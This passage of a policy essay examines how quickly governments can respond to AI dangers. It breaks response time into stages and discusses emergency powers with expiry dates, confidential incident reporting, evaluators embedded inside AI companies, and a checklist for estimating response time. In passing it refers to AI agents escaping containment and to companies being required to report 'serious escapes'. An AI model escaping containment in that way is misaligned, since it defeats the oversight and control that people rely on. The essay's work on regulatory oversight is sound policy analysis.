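This record has a reasonable defence. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, the companies had strong reasons of their own to fix the problem, and California was already investigating under existing law. Four and a half months is also very little time for a legislature, and Congress might have passed a bad law in August that it couldn't get rid of later. But few governments have used the time to specify what they would do after a worse incident, which makes this defence less persuasive.

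The American government had shown weeks earlier that it could act fast. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts that a June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

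Officials could act quickly on Anthropic's models because they already had a power they could stretch to cover them, whereas a rule on containing agents would need a new law or regulation. But acting quickly made them less accountable. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its framework. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the June action stopped a real danger or was a false alarm, and companies can't tell what would trigger another action.

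### Where the time goes

The best way to speed up a response depends on which stage takes longest, for example when a government wants developers to contain their agents better.

| Stage | Months if officials need a new law | Months if they already have the power |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the danger | 1 | 1 |
| The institution hears about it | 1 | 1 |
| Its staff confirm it | 3 | 3 |
| Officials get authority and decide | 18 | 1 |
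| Developers put the measure in place | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 29 | 12 |

Giving officials the power beforehand saves 17 months in this case. Doubling the staff, so that they confirm the danger in half the time, saves a month and a half. The result would be different for an agency like the Federal Reserve, which already has plenty of power and whose delays have other causes.

**Standing expert bodies** shorten the third stage, and they can also warn officials about risks before anything goes wrong. Kornbluh wants an AI agency with its own source of funds, partly so that legislators can't underfund it. She compares the American centre's $10 million with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison is a little unfair, because the centre doesn't approve anything, but it suggests what a licensing agency might cost. Independence is harder to secure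 than money because, as Kornbluh notes, the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will.

**Emergency powers with expiry dates** shorten the fourth stage. American drug law has included such a power since 1984, because chemists kept altering banned drugs slightly to stay ahead of the law. The Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a new drug temporarily after 30 days' notice. The ban lapses after two years but can be extended by one year if a permanent decision is under way. In 2018 the agency used this power to ban a whole family of drugs related to fentanyl. Congress then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. An expiry date means that somebody has to decide again whether to keep a measure, but they can do so without looking at the evidence again. Before each renewal, legislators could require an independent report on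 what the measure has achieved.

Kornbluh also suggests default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. Congress used this approach for hazardous waste in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for various wastes by fixed dates and made burying those wastes illegal if the agency failed. The agency largely met the dates, and industry had a strong reason to help it. A similar default might have hurried the EU's standards bodies. But legislators have to write the default years ahead, when they know least about the technology, and a bad one could take effect because someone else was late.

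**Incident reporting** shortens the first two stages. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. If the mistake was inadvertent and they report it promptly, they usually avoid a penalty. NASA runs the system because people are reluctant to confess to the agency that punishes them. An AI version could also separate collecting reports from punishing mistakes, while still requiring companies to report serious escapes. Companies would need some reward for voluntary reports, since admitting a near miss risks their reputation in a way that an anonymous pilot's report doesn't.

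**Evaluators inside companies** can learn of a problem before anyone writes a formal report. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as employees, and likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

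This arrangement is an improvement on reading a company's published reports, and the companies set it up within months of the first incident. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating would have been impossible from outside. But unlike METR, bank examiners work for a regulator that can give the bank orders, and the law requires the bank to let them in. METR can only publish and persuade, and a company could presumably end the arrangement if it no longer wanted the evaluators there. METR's presence at both companies also suggests that few groups can do this work. Congress or the EU could supply the missing authority by requiring companies to give evaluators access and naming a public body that must respond to their findings.

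**Regulators could use AI** to read documents, check test results and draft rules faster. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, objects that agencies whose incentives have not changed may produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions. He wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for results. He is probably right about rules that an agency already wanted to adopt, because a good drafting tool can produce a justification for almost any of them. The case for AI is stronger where someone can check the answer, for example when it searches thousands of incident reports for a pattern that an official can then verify. In the example above, even an instant analysis would save only three months out of 29. An agency that used a developer's model to inspect that developer would also be relying on the company it was inspecting.

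### Whether a weak institution should try to anticipate

A weak institution that acts early may forbid the wrong thing. People who favour early action often argue that governments are too slow to wait for evidence, but a government with nobody who can test a model will probably also be bad at forecasting and writing rules. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers.

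This objection changes the calculation a good deal. In the earlier break-even example, a government with no chance of responding in time should act once the danger's probability passes 5%. If its early measure cost twice as much and prevented only 30% of the loss, that threshold would rise to about 27%. So being unable to respond in time doesn't by itself justify acting early, because the early measure also has to work.

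The objection isn't a reason to wait, though, because a government that can't forecast well usually can't monitor well either, and will respond badly to evidence when it comes. Parekh reports that many countries are waiting for the United States and China to set the tone, which means relying on two governments that may not share their interests. Small countries could instead borrow expertise, for example by paying for a share of the British institute's testing.

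Process regulation, such as a duty to report escapes, takes much less skill to administer than a ban on a kind of model. A weak institution should therefore start with process regulation, and hire people who can use the information it produces, before taking on powers it can't yet use well. Hiring requires foresight because good testers take years to recruit and train.

### How to estimate a response time

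Officials can estimate their own response time in a few days. They should write down a figure for each stage, even a poor one, because an overall guess tends to leave stages out.

1. Choose one specific warning, such as a test in which a model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task, and one specific measure in response.
2. Find out who would see the evidence first and what obliges them to pass it on. If nothing does, assume that officials will read about it in the news, if at all.
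3. Name the people who would check the claim. Count only those already employed, and ask whether they could get access to the model without the developer's permission.
4. Identify the legal power that covers the measure. If there isn't one, use the time that the last comparable law took, from proposal to enforcement.
5. Add the time that courts, other departments or foreign governments could take if they objected.
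6. Ask developers how long they would need to comply, and check that any standards or outside assessors they would depend on exist.
7. Compare the total with the record. If the institution's last three deadlines slipped by a year, add a year.
8. Estimate the chance that each stage happens on time as well as its length. Five stages with a 90% chance each give only a 59% chance overall, if they are independent.
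9. Rehearse the whole thing at least once a year, starting on a Friday evening with the director away, and replace the estimates with the times that people actually took.
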